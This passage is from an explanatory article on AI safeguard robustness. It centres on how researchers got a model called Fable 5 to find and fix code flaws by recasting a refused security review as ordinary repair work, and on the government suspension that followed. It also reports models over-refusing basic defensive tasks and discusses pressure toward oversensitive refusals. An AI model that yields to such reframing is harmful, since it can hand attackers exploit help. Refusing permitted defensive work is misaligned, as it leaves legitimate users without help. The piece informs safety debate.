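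FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology when it tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found many in chemistry and explosives. Gleave says this is partly because companies started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it, and some have yet to do the same work on other subjects.

He also thinks it is harder to separate safe from dangerous information in chemistry than in biology. Biologists have developed graded scales of risk, such as one from the nonprofit SecureBio, that help a company decide where to draw the line. The names of chemical weapons appear in international treaties. The sensitive information is how to manufacture them, and much of that is ordinary industrial chemistry.

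That difficulty can be only part of the explanation. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attacks in chemistry as well as in biology. Anthropic's practical 2025 classifiers specifically targeted chemical weapons, and they increased refusals across ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Most companies also earn little from chemists, so a wide margin in chemistry should cost them far less than one in programming.

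Lost sales therefore explain caution about cybersecurity much better than they explain weak protection in chemistry. The weak protection seems to come from a shortage of engineers' time, which a company devotes to its highest priorities.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few approved organisations. It had given Fable 5 a much larger cyber safety margin than any earlier model. That day, security workers joked online that they couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

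Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US government officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

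The formal order came that evening. It used export-control law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on software with known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but when they presented the task as ordinary repair work, it found and fixed the flaws. With some manual effort, the researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

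Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to read the report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In her view, they had made defensive requests and got defensive help, which she considered the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She added that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

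Anthropic took a slightly different position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that the finding might be a narrow jailbreak but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also said that if governments recalled models over findings this minor, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

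The government did not explain its technical case in the order. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

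The argument was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block some harmless work as a precaution. The researchers found a jailbreak by the usual definition, but it only unlocked work within that safety margin. Moussouris was judging the work by whether it should be blocked at all. She and the government could both be right about what happened and still disagree about whether it mattered.

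The public evidence supports Anthropic and Moussouris on the more important question of danger. Attackers can use a list of flaws just as defenders can, but they could have got the same list from models already on the market. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter making that point. This evidence warrants some caution because Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer and ran the comparisons itself, and the government may have had unreleased information.

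Wide margins also increase the number of possible bypasses, because getting a model to do harmless work counts as a bypass if the company has forbidden that work. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 review code for simple flaws, which other companies' models did, Amazon's researchers would have had no bypass to report.

### The return, and what Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and says it does so in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July.

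The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an adapted attack. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had been wrong that the company couldn't block the behaviour, but she had correctly said that blocking it would interfere with harmless requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

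Lutnick's letter set conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company falls short or circumstances change.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. It is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These commitments are a lasting burden that is hard to express as a percentage.

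### How the margin has changed since

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content to exempt more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now get through.

Some of that improvement requires no loss of protection, because a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones can block fewer harmless questions without missing more dangerous ones. The rest comes from accepting a narrower safety margin. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement includes no figure for how well the classifier withstands jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

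Professional biologists gained little, because Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The programme resembles Greenblatt's proposal of a separate service for vetted customers. It addresses the fact that the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, a problem that no threshold can solve.

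Cybersecurity has changed more slowly. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 in September because the model was better at hacking. Its classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Do product goals crowd robustness out?

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint of this kind. When he resigned in May 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's team for aligning very capable AI, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he named adversarial robustness among subjects that deserved much more of the company's attention. Since then, Leike has moved to Anthropic, where he helped write both papers on Constitutional Classifiers, and OpenAI has put large amounts of computing power into *GPT-Red* and searching for universal jailbreaks.

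More recently, Gleave has said that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, the company sometimes replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Another company treats the same kind of result as an emergency. He doesn't name either company, and the first may have had a good reason for its response. But his account fits the wide gap between companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

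Gleave sees a similar reluctance about filtering dangerous material out of training data. The method has done well in tests, and OpenAI used it for an open-weight model, but most companies avoid it because they don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Experiments can be affordable, though. He estimates that training a near-copy of one of Nvidia's small models would cost about $100,000, and a 120-billion-parameter one about $2 million.

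Fable 5 fits this story less well, because Anthropic sometimes put safeguards ahead of the product. It accepted months of complaints about over-refusal, moved staff onto safeguards, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that it says "carries real costs for us with customers". But commercial pressure still set the launch date, which determined how crude the classifiers were.

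Business customers have good reason to want agents that resist prompt injection. They gain much less from safeguards against using models for weapons or hacking, and those safeguards subject them to false alarms and data retention. Customer demand is therefore a weak reason to expect the market to prevent misuse, even if it is a tolerably good reason to expect progress on prompt injection.

Government pressure is stronger because it can make a jailbreak cost the developer revenue. Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

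But this pressure doesn't necessarily fall on the companies with the weakest safeguards. According to the official, it applies to models at or above the level of Mythos, so a less capable model can be far easier to jailbreak without prompting an order. The pressure may also encourage the wrong kind of work. A company that fears another sudden order has a strong reason to make its safeguards refuse more borderline requests, which it can do in days, and officials may find those refusals more reassuring than a year of work on a classifier that refuses fewer people. Moussouris thinks every US developer is already under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive.

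The cost argument has weakened since 2023, when O'Gara complained that companies seemed content with models that misbehave. For weapons-related requests, Anthropic has published a method that costs little to run and rarely blocks harmless queries, so a company that still leaves chemistry unprotected can't easily blame running costs. In cybersecurity, robustness conflicts with the product as much as ever, because customers and attackers want many of the same things.
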